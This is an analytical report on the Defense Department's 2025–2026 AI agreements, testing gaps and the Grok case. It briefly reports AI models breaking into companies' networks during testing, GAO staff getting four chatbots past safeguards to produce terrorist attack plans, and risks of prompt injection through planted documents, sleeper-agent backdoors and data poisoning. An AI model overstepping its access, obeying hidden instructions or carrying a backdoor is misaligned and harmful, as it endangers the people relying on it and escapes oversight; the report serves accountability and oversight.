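The table lists kinds of terms that would give a buyer some control over safety and reliability, and shows what is known about each in the 2025 agreements. A term is "present" if The Intercept quoted or described it, "not found" if neither Intercept article mentions it, and "redacted" if the government blacked out the text under a relevant heading. The first five rows cover access and advice, and the rest are closer to safety conditions.

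| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the company's best models | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| Briefings on model performance | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| Risk forecasting and threat exercises | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| Tabletop exercises | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| Seminars on responsible AI | Not found | Not found | Present | Not found |
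| Developer's duty to test its model | Not found in 2025; redacted in 2026 | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Government's right to test the model | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Acceptance threshold | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Notice of model changes | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Incident reporting | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
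| Security requirements | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Access to model weights | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Remedies for a failed test | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Limits on use | Present, by OpenAI's account | Not found | Not found | Not found |

Some of the terms marked "present" come close to those marked "not found", and the differences matter.

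A briefing on model performance implies that someone has tested the model, but a company that only has to give a briefing can choose which tests to run and which results to present. It could report an excellent score on English documents and leave out a poor one on Arabic documents without saying anything false. A testing duty would specify the tasks, and a strong one would require the company to hand over all the results.

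Department staff with access to the models can run their own tests, which may be enough for simple questions. For example, an office can check how well a model extracts part numbers from invoices by giving it a thousand invoices and counting the errors. Testing for misuse or deliberate attack is harder. Testers may need permission to try to break the model's safeguards, which commercial terms of service often prohibit, and they need the developer to keep the same version available until they finish. A contractual right to test would settle both points in advance.

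The forecasting clause covers risks from "subsequent near-term frontier AI models or features", so the department would get some warning about future models. But that warning is too general to serve as notice of a particular model change. For example, an office that uses AI to schedule deliveries needs to know in advance if an update may change how the model reads dates.

Incident reporting is complicated because the developer may not see the incident. When Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. His answer suggests that a duty on the developer to report incidents would be of limited use in classified operations. The department would have to tell the developer what went wrong, or have enough information about the model to investigate by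 itself. The answer doesn't prove that Anthropic's agreement lacked a reporting clause, and the military could have been using Claude through another contract.

"Not found" is most likely to be misleading in the security row. The companies were to receive sensitive data and attend classified briefings, and the government has standing rules about who may do either. Some security requirements therefore almost certainly applied, whether through the agreement or another rule. They would have protected military secrets without making a model's answers more accurate.

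A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine its behavior. With a copy of them, the department could run the model on its own machines, keep one version unchanged for years and test it without the developer watching. Developers guard the weights because a leaked copy would let others use the model without paying. The agreements gave the department access to models, which normally means sending requests to software that the company controls. It isn't clear how hard the department would push for more than that. *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Business Law Today, 2026) calls the department's strategies for acquiring intellectual property rights in AI systems "conflicted".

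The department did not need a special clause to stop spending on a disappointing prototype. It had committed only about 1 percent of each contract's ceiling and could decline to fund further work. But that would end the work without getting the fault repaired, and an official who needed the prototype might prefer to keep a flawed one.

OpenAI said in June 2025 that all use had to comply with its usage policies. This is the only entry in the table based on a company's statement. A company can usually revise its usage policy, so the protection depends on whether the agreement covered only the version in force at signing or later versions too, which is unclear from OpenAI's statement.

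### How much could the redactions hide?

The records are firm evidence that the terms marked "present" exist, but weaker evidence that the others are absent. A threshold, a retesting rule or a list of forbidden uses could be in the redacted text or in an attachment the government has not released, such as a test plan.

OpenAI's disputed amendment has a section headed "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models". The February 2026 contract has the same heading, but the government redacted everything under it. From the heading alone, the redacted section could contain a demanding test with a numerical pass mark, or it could oblige OpenAI to make its models more willing to carry out military requests.

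The same contract has a section called "System Oversight", also fully redacted. None of the documents The Intercept received about Google's and xAI's equivalent agreements has such a section, but the government had not yet produced those companies' contracts for classified networks, so the difference does not establish that only OpenAI accepted oversight. "Oversight" could mean that OpenAI watches how the military uses its models, that the military watches OpenAI, or just that the two sides meet every month.

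Other parts of the military have released even less. The Air Force Research Laboratory paid a company more than $100,000 in connection with a test of generative AI. When reporters requested the records, they received whole pages of redactions, according to 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages*. It is impossible to tell from those pages what the Air Force was testing for or whether the test was rigorous.

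Still, "not found" is fairly credible evidence that the legible text contains no threshold, but not that it lacks ordinary security terms. The Intercept was looking for limits on what the military could do, and its article about refusals centers on a three-word phrase in a list of deliverables. If a legible clause had required a model to stay below a stated error rate, the reporter would probably have mentioned it. The reporter could more easily have passed over a routine clause on cybersecurity or record-keeping.

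The parties' public silence is weak evidence that the 2025 contracts lacked strict safety or testing conditions. Nobody was pressing the companies for details that year, and their announcements left out most of what the agreements contained, including the risk forecasting exercises in some cases. They could have left out a testing clause too. OpenAI did publish limits on domestic surveillance in *Our agreement with the Department of War* in 2026, but it was defending itself in a public dispute at the time.

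### Advice about risk and duties to reduce it

Most of the safety-related work described in the legible text is advice. The companies had to tell the department about risks, but it isn't clear that they had to do anything else about them.

In a forecasting session, a developer might predict that its next model will sometimes obey malicious instructions hidden in a document. An enemy could plant such a document for an intelligence analyst to find. Giving the warning fulfills the developer's duty to forecast, and the department must then decide whether to avoid the new model, keep it away from untrusted documents or ask for a repair. A duty to reduce the risk would instead require the developer to bring the failure rate below an agreed level before the department accepted the model, and to bear the cost if it could not.

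Two phrases in the agreements could narrow the gap. The first is "mitigate the associated risks", which the forecasting is partly meant to help the department do. As quoted, the wording describes a benefit the department hopes to get from understanding the risks better, and doesn't make the developer responsible for mitigating them. The second is "iterative refinement". A developer that has agreed to keep refining a model could spend some of that effort on a safety fault, and the department could ask it to, but the stated target of the refinement is real-world military problems. If the two disagreed about whether a fault was worth fixing, the outcome would depend on text that is redacted or unreported.

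Advice can still be valuable, because an agency needs the developer's help to do a good job of the risk assessments that the NSM-25 framework required. The 2025 agreements fit an arrangement in which companies provide information and the government decides what to do with it. That was a defensible way to start a project that was still looking for applications.

The arrangement depends on the customer listening to the supplier's advice, which is not binding. In its 2026 complaint over the supply-chain risk designation (which appears in *Anthropic Sues Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*), Anthropic wrote that it had expressed "strongly held views about the limitations of its AI services" during its talks with the department, and accused the department of responding with public insults and an ultimatum. This is one side's account of the dispute, and the talks concerned a later contract. But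 if the account is roughly right, the department heard a developer's warning about what its model could not safely do and still insisted on its own terms.

### Should developers forecast the risks of their own products?

The agreements assign the forecasting to the developers because, according to the contract text, frontier AI companies have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and a clear view of the next wave of the technology, so they can help the department avoid "strategic surprise". CDAO made a broader version of this argument in its July 2025 announcement, saying the awards would bring in the best American frontier AI talent to work on the department's problems.

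This makes a good deal of sense. A developer works with a new model for weeks or months before anyone outside can use it, and knows which safety tests the model failed during training and which capabilities appeared unexpectedly. An official who considers a model's risks only after public release will start late and may miss problems that appear only in the training records.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, finds the reason dubious and thinks the arrangement is dangerous. She told The Intercept that frontier companies' forecasts so far contain little evidence and focus on risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race or speculative threats to human existence. She sees a conflict of interest in asking companies to report the risks of their own products. She also considers it undemocratic to let them settle questions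 that lives depend on, and would rather have independent assessors do it.

The 2025 paper *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* makes the same argument in very similar words and adds some history. It defines a risk threshold as the level of risk that a society or individual is willing to withstand. During the Cold War, analysts of nuclear systems helped establish the thresholds that engineers still apply to defense and safety-critical systems. Governments have not agreed on thresholds for AI, and the paper argues that AI companies and AI safety organizations have set their own instead.

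The objection is more precise if we separate forecasting a risk from deciding how much of it to accept. A developer may well be the best source for an estimate that its model will misread one report in 500. The government should decide whether that error rate is acceptable for choosing targets or for ordering spare parts. The quoted text assigns only the forecasting to the developer. But if an agreement has no threshold and the department sets none elsewhere, the developer in effect does both, because its own judgment that the model is ready to release becomes the standard.

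The companies have a conflict of interest that can distort their forecasts. A company hoping for a production contract has a reason to play down its product's faults. It also has a reason to exaggerate what China or another adversary will soon do with AI, because a worried customer will buy more. The content of the forecasting sessions is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether either distortion occurred.

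Khlaaf also pointed to recent disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' computer networks during testing. She questioned whether companies with such a record were fit to help build safeguards for the military. The incidents raise serious doubts about the companies' control of their models, and about their forecasting if they did not expect the break-ins. But the public knows about the break-ins because the companies disclosed them, which is evidence against the idea that developers will report only risks that make them look good. Voluntary disclosure is still a weak protection, since a company can stop whenever it becomes too damaging.

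Her worry about speed is harder to answer. Soon after the awards, she told DefenseScoop that military testing and the related risk assessments normally take much longer than these four contracts allow, according to AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. The department expected the prototype work to finish in about a year. If independent testing can't keep up, officials will rely more on the developer's forecast because it is the only one they have.

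The department could reduce the conflict of interest while still using the developers' knowledge. It could ask for written forecasts with probabilities and later compare them with what happened, so that a company that kept missing its own model's faults would lose credibility. With four suppliers, it could also compare their forecasts and ask why only one of them mentioned a particular weakness. This comparison would not expose a risk that all four preferred to ignore. Finding such a risk would take an assessor who has no model to sell and has access to the models and the developers' test results. The agreements reportedly give access to the department, but nothing in the quoted text entitles it to share that access with outside testers.

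## Who tested the models before and during military use?

Even without a testing clause, the Defense Department could run simple tests on the four companies' models. Government staff examined one model, xAI's Grok, before xAI got its award, and other officials examined it again later. But when a reporter asked in 2025 whether CDAO had vetted the four models before signing, the office did not say that it had. By June 2026, 1.5 million people were using the department's AI portal, but the department had published no figures on how often the portal's answers were wrong.

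### What each kind of test can find

A commercial model can go through four kinds of checks before a soldier relies on it, and each finds different faults. Suppose an Army mechanic asks a chatbot how tightly to fasten a helicopter bolt.

The developer tests the model first. It can measure how often the model's answers contain made-up facts, whether users can get around its safeguards, and whether it can provide dangerous information about making weapons. The developer probably hasn't tested the model on the maintenance manual for a particular military helicopter, which may not be public.

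In developmental testing, government test teams work alongside the engineers to check whether a system meets its requirements while it is still being built. They might ask the chatbot 500 questions from the manual and find that it confuses two versions of the helicopter. The engineers can then fix the fault before anyone depends on the answers.

Operational testing has ordinary users try the system in realistic conditions. A laboratory test would miss that the mechanics type in abbreviations late at night, and that some of them accept an answer without opening the manual. *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a similar surprise at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with a program that flies fighter aircraft. The program easily beat a human pilot in simulation, but in a real plane the safety pilots kept switching it off because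 its novel maneuvers made them want to take over.

The last check is the authorization to operate. Security officials examine the network, the software and the cloud service that will host the model. The Impact Level indicates how sensitive the data may be. The officials can find weak access controls or ways the manual could leak, but they do not check whether the chatbot's answers are true, so an authorized system could still give the mechanic the wrong figure.

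Authorization is also slow, routinely taking three to six months or longer in all three military departments, according to *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a Navy engineering officer. In the Army, approval for the office network does not cover devices in the field, which need a separate assessment. Yet in a January 2026 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told CDAO to arrange for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of their public release. He also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

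The department can save some time by accepting an authorization that another office has already granted. If the cloud service stays the same, much of the old security review still applies. But a new model may make different mistakes from the old one, and somebody has to look for them within the same 30 days.

### The department's method for testing AI

Four months before the first award, the Department of Defense's developmental testing office released the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which sets out a method for government test teams. The guidebook starts from the problem that testers cannot check an AI system exhaustively. Engineers can read the rules in an ordinary program for calculating fuel loads and test each one. A large language model may have billions of parameters with no straightforward meaning for a tester to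 inspect, and a small change in a question can change the answer. If the model answers 500 questions correctly, testers learn less about how it will answer the next one than they would with ordinary software. Frequent updates also make testing harder.

The guidebook's remedy is to test early and throughout development. Testers help write the requirements so that they can measure each one. They examine the training data, then the model, then the whole system, including whether people trust it to the right degree. They can supplement trials with formal methods, which prove mathematically that a system will behave within stated limits.

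Much of this is hard to apply to a frontier model that a company has already trained. The department's testers could join the prototype work, but they had missed the original training. Formal methods can't currently prove that a large language model will never misstate a bolt setting. They are more promising for the software around the model, where engineers might prove, for example, that the system cannot place an order until a person approves it.

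The first edition also left the special problems of testing generative AI to later ones. The Department of Defense (2024) acknowledged the gap in December 2024, when it published the findings of Task Force Lima, its study group on generative AI. The findings listed hallucinations (invented statements that a model presents as fact) and "limited test and evaluation techniques" among the technology's current problems. CDAO released its toolkit for generative AI the same month, which gave project teams some help, but they did not have to use it.

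A 2024 manual by the department's operational testing office sets a stricter rule, which Courtney explains as requiring government test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. Officials can't easily confirm this for a model trained on much of the internet unless the company discloses its training data. They can avoid the problem by writing new questions or using documents that were never public.

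Testers also lack a common standard for how much evidence is enough. Courtney gives the example of an AI system that predicts when aircraft engines need maintenance. If the Navy adapted it for ship turbines, Navy testers would not even have to read the Air Force's results. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, says the department has no standardized, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI, although it began a pilot with the company Scale AI in February 2024. The memo proposes testing models before the department awards a contract and having CDAO staff try to break them.

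Outside research won't easily fill the gap. CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation* reports that only about 2 percent of the AI benchmark studies found in its search concerned defense, and most of those dealt with text-based cyberattacks or biosecurity. Officers who want to know how well a model plans fuel deliveries would probably have to organize the test themselves.

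### Did CDAO vet the four models before the awards?

Soon after the July 2025 awards, DefenseScoop asked CDAO what it had done to establish that the models could be trusted for military work. An official replied by email, mostly about future plans: "As part of the protoyping effort, DOD will assess both the opportunities and risks" of the models. The official, who declined to answer follow-up questions, added that the office was "exercising risk management practices throughout the technology lifecycle."

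The answer leaves unclear whether anyone tested the models beforehand. The most natural reading is that CDAO meant to assess them during the prototype work. Waiting would be reasonable for tests that depended on tasks nobody had chosen yet. But before signing the contracts, CDAO could have tested for weaknesses that matter for almost any task, such as a tendency to obey malicious instructions hidden in a document.

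Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who was the first director of CDAO's predecessor, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought CDAO had missed an easy opportunity to say plainly that it would work with the companies to understand their testing. He had no objection to experiments, but he said the department would need both the companies' test results and the ability to run its own tests before anyone used the models in operations. He was also sure that people in the Pentagon were already using such models without permission. If so, cautious contracts would not have prevented people from using untested models.

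Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute wanted testing to come earlier. She argued that independent assessment has always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems, and that the published results for the four commercial models suggested they would fall short of the usual defense thresholds. She accepted that some research contracts can skip such checks, but not these, because CDAO had announced them as work on critical national security challenges. She also thought that experiments could do harm. If the department fine-tunes a model on secret data, an outsider may be able to extract some of it by studying the model's answers. A model could also contain a "sleeper agent", harmful behavior that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears.

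The two mainly disagree about whether the department can safely experiment with a model it hasn't tested, and that depends on the experiment. A logistics office that tries out a chatbot on public shipping timetables risks little. If the office fine-tunes the model on classified plans, Khlaaf's warning about extraction applies in full, even if no commander ever acts on an answer.

Of the four companies, only Anthropic replied to DefenseScoop. It gave no details of any testing with or for the department, but said it conducted "rigorous safety testing" and had been among the first AI labs to get ISO/IEC 42001 certification. That is an international standard for how an organization manages AI, so certification doesn't establish that a model is accurate. Anthropic also cited public leaderboards on which Claude did well at resisting manipulation and avoiding hallucinations. The leaderboards are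 more relevant than the certification, but they don't cover military tasks.

Shanahan had wanted to know whether the companies had given the government their model weights. Anthropic answered, "we do not share our model weights". The department could still test Claude with prompts as much as its access allowed, but it could not inspect the model's internals in its own laboratory.

### Cuts at the operational testing office

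On May 27, 2025, almost three weeks before the first award, Hegseth ordered a reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress requires the Pentagon to have this office, which oversees the testing of major weapons and reports the results to the secretary and Congress. The order reduced its staff from 94 (82 civilians and 12 service members) to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader), according to Military Times (2025).

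The official reason was efficiency. Hegseth said an internal review had identified "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that affected the department's ability to deploy the best systems quickly. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

Staff numbers understate the cut, because the office spent much of its money on contractors. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* reported that Hegseth also eliminated most of the contract staff, between 100 and 200 people, although the director could ask for more money after 60 days. In *The Pentagon’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, the office's last two directors, Schmidt and Guertin (2025), put the loss at 80 percent of its resources.

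Douglas Schmidt and Nickolas Guertin used to run the Pentagon's test office, so they have a reason to defend it but also know firsthand what it finds. Independent tests, they write, have repeatedly exposed critical flaws that demonstrations and contractors' reports missed. They argue that less testing would not speed up adoption, because commanders hesitate to rely on a system whose limits they don't know. They would like to automate more of the work, but warn that the department is losing its testers before it has reliable tools to replace them. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross called the cuts to the office "dangerous", according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025).

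Khlaaf cited the cuts as a sign that the department wanted to adopt AI without its traditional checks. Their direct effect on the four prototypes was probably small, because the office concentrates on major weapons and might never have looked at a chatbot for staff work, even without the cuts. They would matter more if a frontier model became part of a weapon or a command system. The office also wrote the rule on independent test data, and it now has fewer people to keep its guidance up to date.

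### The Grok case

On July 8, 2025, six days before the department announced xAI's award, Grok praised Adolf Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". Someone had apparently told it to "not shy away" from certain claims by adding an instruction to its system prompt, the standing text that shapes every answer. xAI later removed the instruction, according to FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*.

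Even a careful test in June would not have caught a change that xAI made in July. To guard against such failures, the department would need to control the system prompt in its own version, or at least get a warning before the company changed it. Khlaaf concluded more broadly that a company that can nudge its model toward a view has too much control over any military system built on it.

In September 2025, Senator Warren wrote to Hegseth asking, among other things, who would be accountable if Grok caused operational or security failures (Office of Senator Warren, *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk’s “Grok”*, 2025). The department did not discuss the letter in public. A spokesperson said it replies to members of Congress directly, so Warren may have received an unpublished answer (DefenseScoop, *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon’s ‘uniquely troubling’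 deal with Musk-owned xAI*).

By then some officials had tested Grok. The fullest account is The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026), which relies heavily on anonymous sources. The table combines that account with officials' public statements. GSA is the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, and NSA is the National Security Agency, the part of the Defense Department that collects electronic intelligence.

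| Who assessed Grok | When | Reported result | Basis for the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | November 2024 | Security concerns that other models, including Claude, did not raise | People familiar with a classified review |
| CDAO under President Biden | Before the change of president in January 2025 | Weak safeguards, obscure training data and too little red teaming (deliberate attempts by xAI to break its own model); the office declined to pursue Grok | People familiar with the matter |
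| GSA's AI safety team | Summer 2025 | Agencies could use Grok 4 within the team's guidelines | A GSA official |
| The Pentagon's responsible-AI team | Before mid-February 2026 | Safety problems, and doubts about whether Grok met government ethics and standards | People familiar with internal memos |
| A GSA team studying AI | By February 2026 | A tendency toward "unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations" | A quotation from the team's report |
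| The Defense Department | August 2026 | Authorization at Impact Level 5 | The department's press releases |

GSA's two seemingly contradictory results may both be right. In 2025 its testers tried to reproduce the antisemitic output, looked for systematic bias and concluded that agencies could use Grok 4 under certain guidelines. The later criticism concerns "unguarded configurations", which presumably means Grok without additional filters or instructions. A model that is acceptable with those protections can be unsafe without them. The safety of the military's version therefore depends heavily on its protections, which the department has not described in its public statements about the launch.

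The anonymous claims deserve some caution. The Journal reported that Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, left in February 2026 partly because he felt safety had become an afterthought. When the paper contacted him, Johnson neither confirmed nor denied this and pointed to a post praising his team. The claim that Grok is unusually open to data poisoning, the corruption of data a model learns from, comes from unnamed people who had reviewed Grok for the government. But the accounts come from several agencies and are broadly consistent, and one includes a direct quotation from an official report.

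In the statement the Journal quotes, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department was excited to have xAI on board and looked forward to deploying Grok, but he did not address the criticisms. Some officials had also found Grok useful in war games because it was good at imitating an adversary. Weak safeguards might well make a model better at playing a ruthless enemy, so the same trait could be a strength or a weakness depending on the test.

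In a letter on February 9, 2026, a group of senators objected to Hegseth's announcement that Grok would join the department's network (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). Two weeks later, a defense official confirmed that xAI had signed an agreement covering classified systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). On March 15, Warren (2026) asked Hegseth whether the department had done any testing and evaluation of Grok, "as is typical in all other DoD acquisition contexts", and whether it had required xAI to fix the problems that NSA and GSA had found.

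A model may not be in use even after its developer has signed an agreement. In March the department described Grok as "onboarded" to classified infrastructure but "not yet being used" there, according to Claw Times, a minor site citing TechCrunch. *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that by June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude on classified systems. It isn't known what a model had to do to pass.

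On August 31, 2026, Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini on GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal. Both had clearance for Impact Level 5, the highest level for sensitive unclassified data, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Officials had said in December 2025 that the two models would follow soon. Worries about Grok can't fully explain the delay, because ChatGPT was added on the same day.

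Grok was tested, and the NSA's review led some parts of the Pentagon to avoid it. But none of the critical findings is known to have required the department to wait or xAI to fix anything. xAI released new versions between the NSA review and the launch that may have fixed the faults, but the department has published no retest showing whether they did.

### Testing without a purchase

Federal officials can also test models that the government hasn't bought. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, has voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate models before release. It concentrates on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Such tests show whether a model could help someone carry out an attack, which a military planner would want to know, but they don't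 show whether it can summarize a report correctly.

President Trump extended voluntary testing with an executive order on June 2, 2026. The NSA uses classified benchmarks to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models" (Ropes & Gray, 2026). Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. This access is meant to help find dangerous flaws in time to fix them, but developers can decline to take part.

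Officials had until August 1 to design the detailed framework. On September 9 a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, was still asking the White House to make it public. Some secrecy is sensible, because a published benchmark for cyberattacks could help attackers and let developers train for the test. The review's rules are less sensitive, and without seeing them outsiders can't judge how demanding it is.

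The order could be more useful to the Defense Department than to other agencies, because the NSA is part of the department and could pass its results to the military's AI buyers. Those buyers would still need a separate test for reliability. A memorandum that Trump signed on June 6 comes closer to requiring one. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that the memorandum tells national security agencies to use "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" to assure the reliability, among other qualities, of their AI systems. The agencies are responsible for doing this, and they still have to decide how reliable the systems must be.

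On September 29, 2026, six companies also signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, so the accord covers all four suppliers from 2025. Vice President JD Vance presented it as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

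In December the administration and the companies agreed on deadlines for four goals of a "nonbinding accord" (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026, quoting Semafor). The companies are to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026, and the dates for control standards and board reviews fall in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026), so the auditors will be in place before the standards are due. An auditor could discover that a company skipped its own safety tests, which any customer would benefit from knowing. But the Defense Department would benefit only if it saw the findings and they covered the versions its staff use.

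Investigators can also test a model that is already on the market. In November 2026 GAO reported that its staff had got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to produce viable plans for terrorist attacks, according to *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026). The safeguards failed on all four suppliers' models, although Grok had the worst reputation among federal testers.

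### How reliable is GenAI.mil?

The department opened GenAI.mil in December 2025 with a version of Gemini and offered it to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. The number of users grew from 80,000 to 1.5 million in six months. By then, the department had still not disclosed error rates, accuracy metrics or any internal assessment of the portal's output, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*.

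Officials have talked mostly about time saved. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the tool could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200 (Fortune, 2026). That gain is impressive if the five hours include checking the draft against its sources, but otherwise some of the saving comes from skipping that check.

The Next Web considers such office work relatively low-risk because a human reviewer can catch a wrong statistic in a draft. Khlaaf, who is more worried, told DefenseScoop that small errors in administrative work can accumulate and eventually reach intelligence or military decisions. Which of them is right depends largely on how carefully people review the drafts, which the department could test by planting known errors in a sample and counting how many the reviewers catch.

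A DefenseScoop reviewer who tried GenAI.mil reported in early 2026 that it analyzed data quickly and usefully, but that its tool for producing documents "fails regularly", often over tables and fonts, and that it couldn't produce a downloadable spreadsheet. The review focuses less on false statements in well-formatted documents, which are much harder to notice than a missing spreadsheet.

The US Army War College has published one of the few military evaluations of the suppliers' models. In a pilot called MilBench, faculty panels gave ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2 the oral examination that the college uses for its own students. No examiner failed any of the models. This is good evidence that they can discuss strategy at the level the college expects of senior officers. It is weaker evidence of how well they work on GenAI.mil, where the versions and settings may differ.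 Users there typically want a correct form or a faithful summary, and no faculty panel questions the answers.

When ChatGPT joined the portal, the department said staff could use it for planning but did not specify whether that included military operations. NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok* reports that a Pentagon official, asked about intelligence analysis, targeting and decisions to use force, did not address those uses and said the tools were certified for controlled unclassified information at Impact Level 5. In May, the department had announced a separate effort to put commercial models on classified networks, at Impact Levels 6 and 7, to support troops' decisions.

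## What terms did the department seek when it renegotiated in 2026?

The Defense Department needed new agreements to move the models onto classified networks. In the negotiations, it mainly sought a lawful-use clause, which would allow any legal use of a model even if the developer's own policy prohibited it. It also asked OpenAI for models that rarely refuse a request, although OpenAI says it never agreed to that. None of the publicly known 2026 terms sets a maximum error rate.

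### The January memorandum

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the department's position in an AI strategy memorandum, which the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9. Most of it is about speed, data and computing power, but a paragraph on "responsible AI" contains two orders about buying AI. Hegseth gave the under secretary for acquisition until July 8 (180 days) to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He gave CDAO until April 9 (90 days) to create benchmarks for "model objectivity" and make them a primary criterion for choosing models.

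If a developer's policy forbids weapons work, a Navy engineer who uses its model to help write torpedo guidance software is breaking the developer's terms, and the company could object or close the account. A lawful-use clause would allow the engineer to use the model for this work as long as the work is legal. The clause doesn't change the model, however, which may still refuse because its developer trained it to. A buyer that wants the torpedo code written also has to negotiate about refusals.

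Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, told WashingtonExec (2026) that making the clause standard "changes the bargaining posture", because the government then has to justify adding oversight. The word "lawful" also leaves a lot open to interpretation. The law firm Thompson Hine's *Government Increases Compliance Obligations for Contractors Providing or Using AI* points out that a similar federal clause, for "any lawful Government purpose", does not define the phrase.

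The memorandum doesn't specify what kind of test CDAO should use for its objectivity benchmarks. Hegseth wanted to keep out models whose "ideological 'tuning'" stops them from giving objectively truthful answers. CDAO could test for that with thousands of factual questions with known answers, which would also catch invented facts and could make the benchmarks the most useful part of the memorandum for reliability. Or it could ask about contested political subjects and look for a slant, which might have little to do with reliability, since a model could do well on that test and still get the range of a missile wrong.

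In a speech three days later, Hegseth defined responsible AI as "objectively truthful" capabilities that the department employs securely and within the law, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). He said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". His definition omitted the audits and the off switch that the department's 2020 principles asked for. The memorandum doesn't repeal those principles by name, but it orders CDAO to align all existing AI guidance with the new strategy.

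The same memorandum created the Barrier Removal Board, which can waive non-statutory rules. Hegseth's list of "blockers" to eliminate includes test and evaluation, along with contracting, hiring and security authorizations. Tillipman noticed that the memorandum doesn't mention compensating controls, the substitute precautions an organization normally takes when it waives a rule. Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons, is a department rule, not a statute, so on a plain reading the board could waive parts of it.

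Officials seem to have met the substance of the lawful-use requirement by the deadline. OpenAI had accepted "all lawful purposes" by the end of February, and eight companies had agreements for "lawful operational use" by May 1. But the clause's wording was still unpublished in February, and the department does not appear to have released a standard text since. The department's May announcement doesn't mention the objectivity benchmarks, which were due three weeks earlier. The memorandum set no date for the board to start work.

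### OpenAI's amendments

The most detailed record of what the department asked for comes from its negotiations with OpenAI. The Intercept reported that on February 6, 2026, OpenAI and the government signed a document in which the company agreed to the contents of an expanded amendment called P00003. The P00003 text that the government released under the Freedom of Information Act lists testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables, and defines them as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates".

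OpenAI says the department proposed this wording and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. A department spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. His denial is narrower than the company's, since it would be true even if a superseded amendment had contained the phrase. The government's lawyer first confirmed that the text was the signed version, then retracted that and promised the correct document without giving a date. Trevor Tiedeman, an aide in the department's research and engineering office, suggested the text might be a draft but could not explain why the department had released it.

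The February 6 signatures don't show which text of P00003 the two sides signed. The executed amendment would show that, but neither side had produced it when The Intercept published its article in September.

Either way, OpenAI's own account confirms that the department asked for minimal refusals. If that account is right, it is also evidence that the department's leverage had limits, because OpenAI turned down a demand about its safeguards and signed a bigger deal three weeks later.

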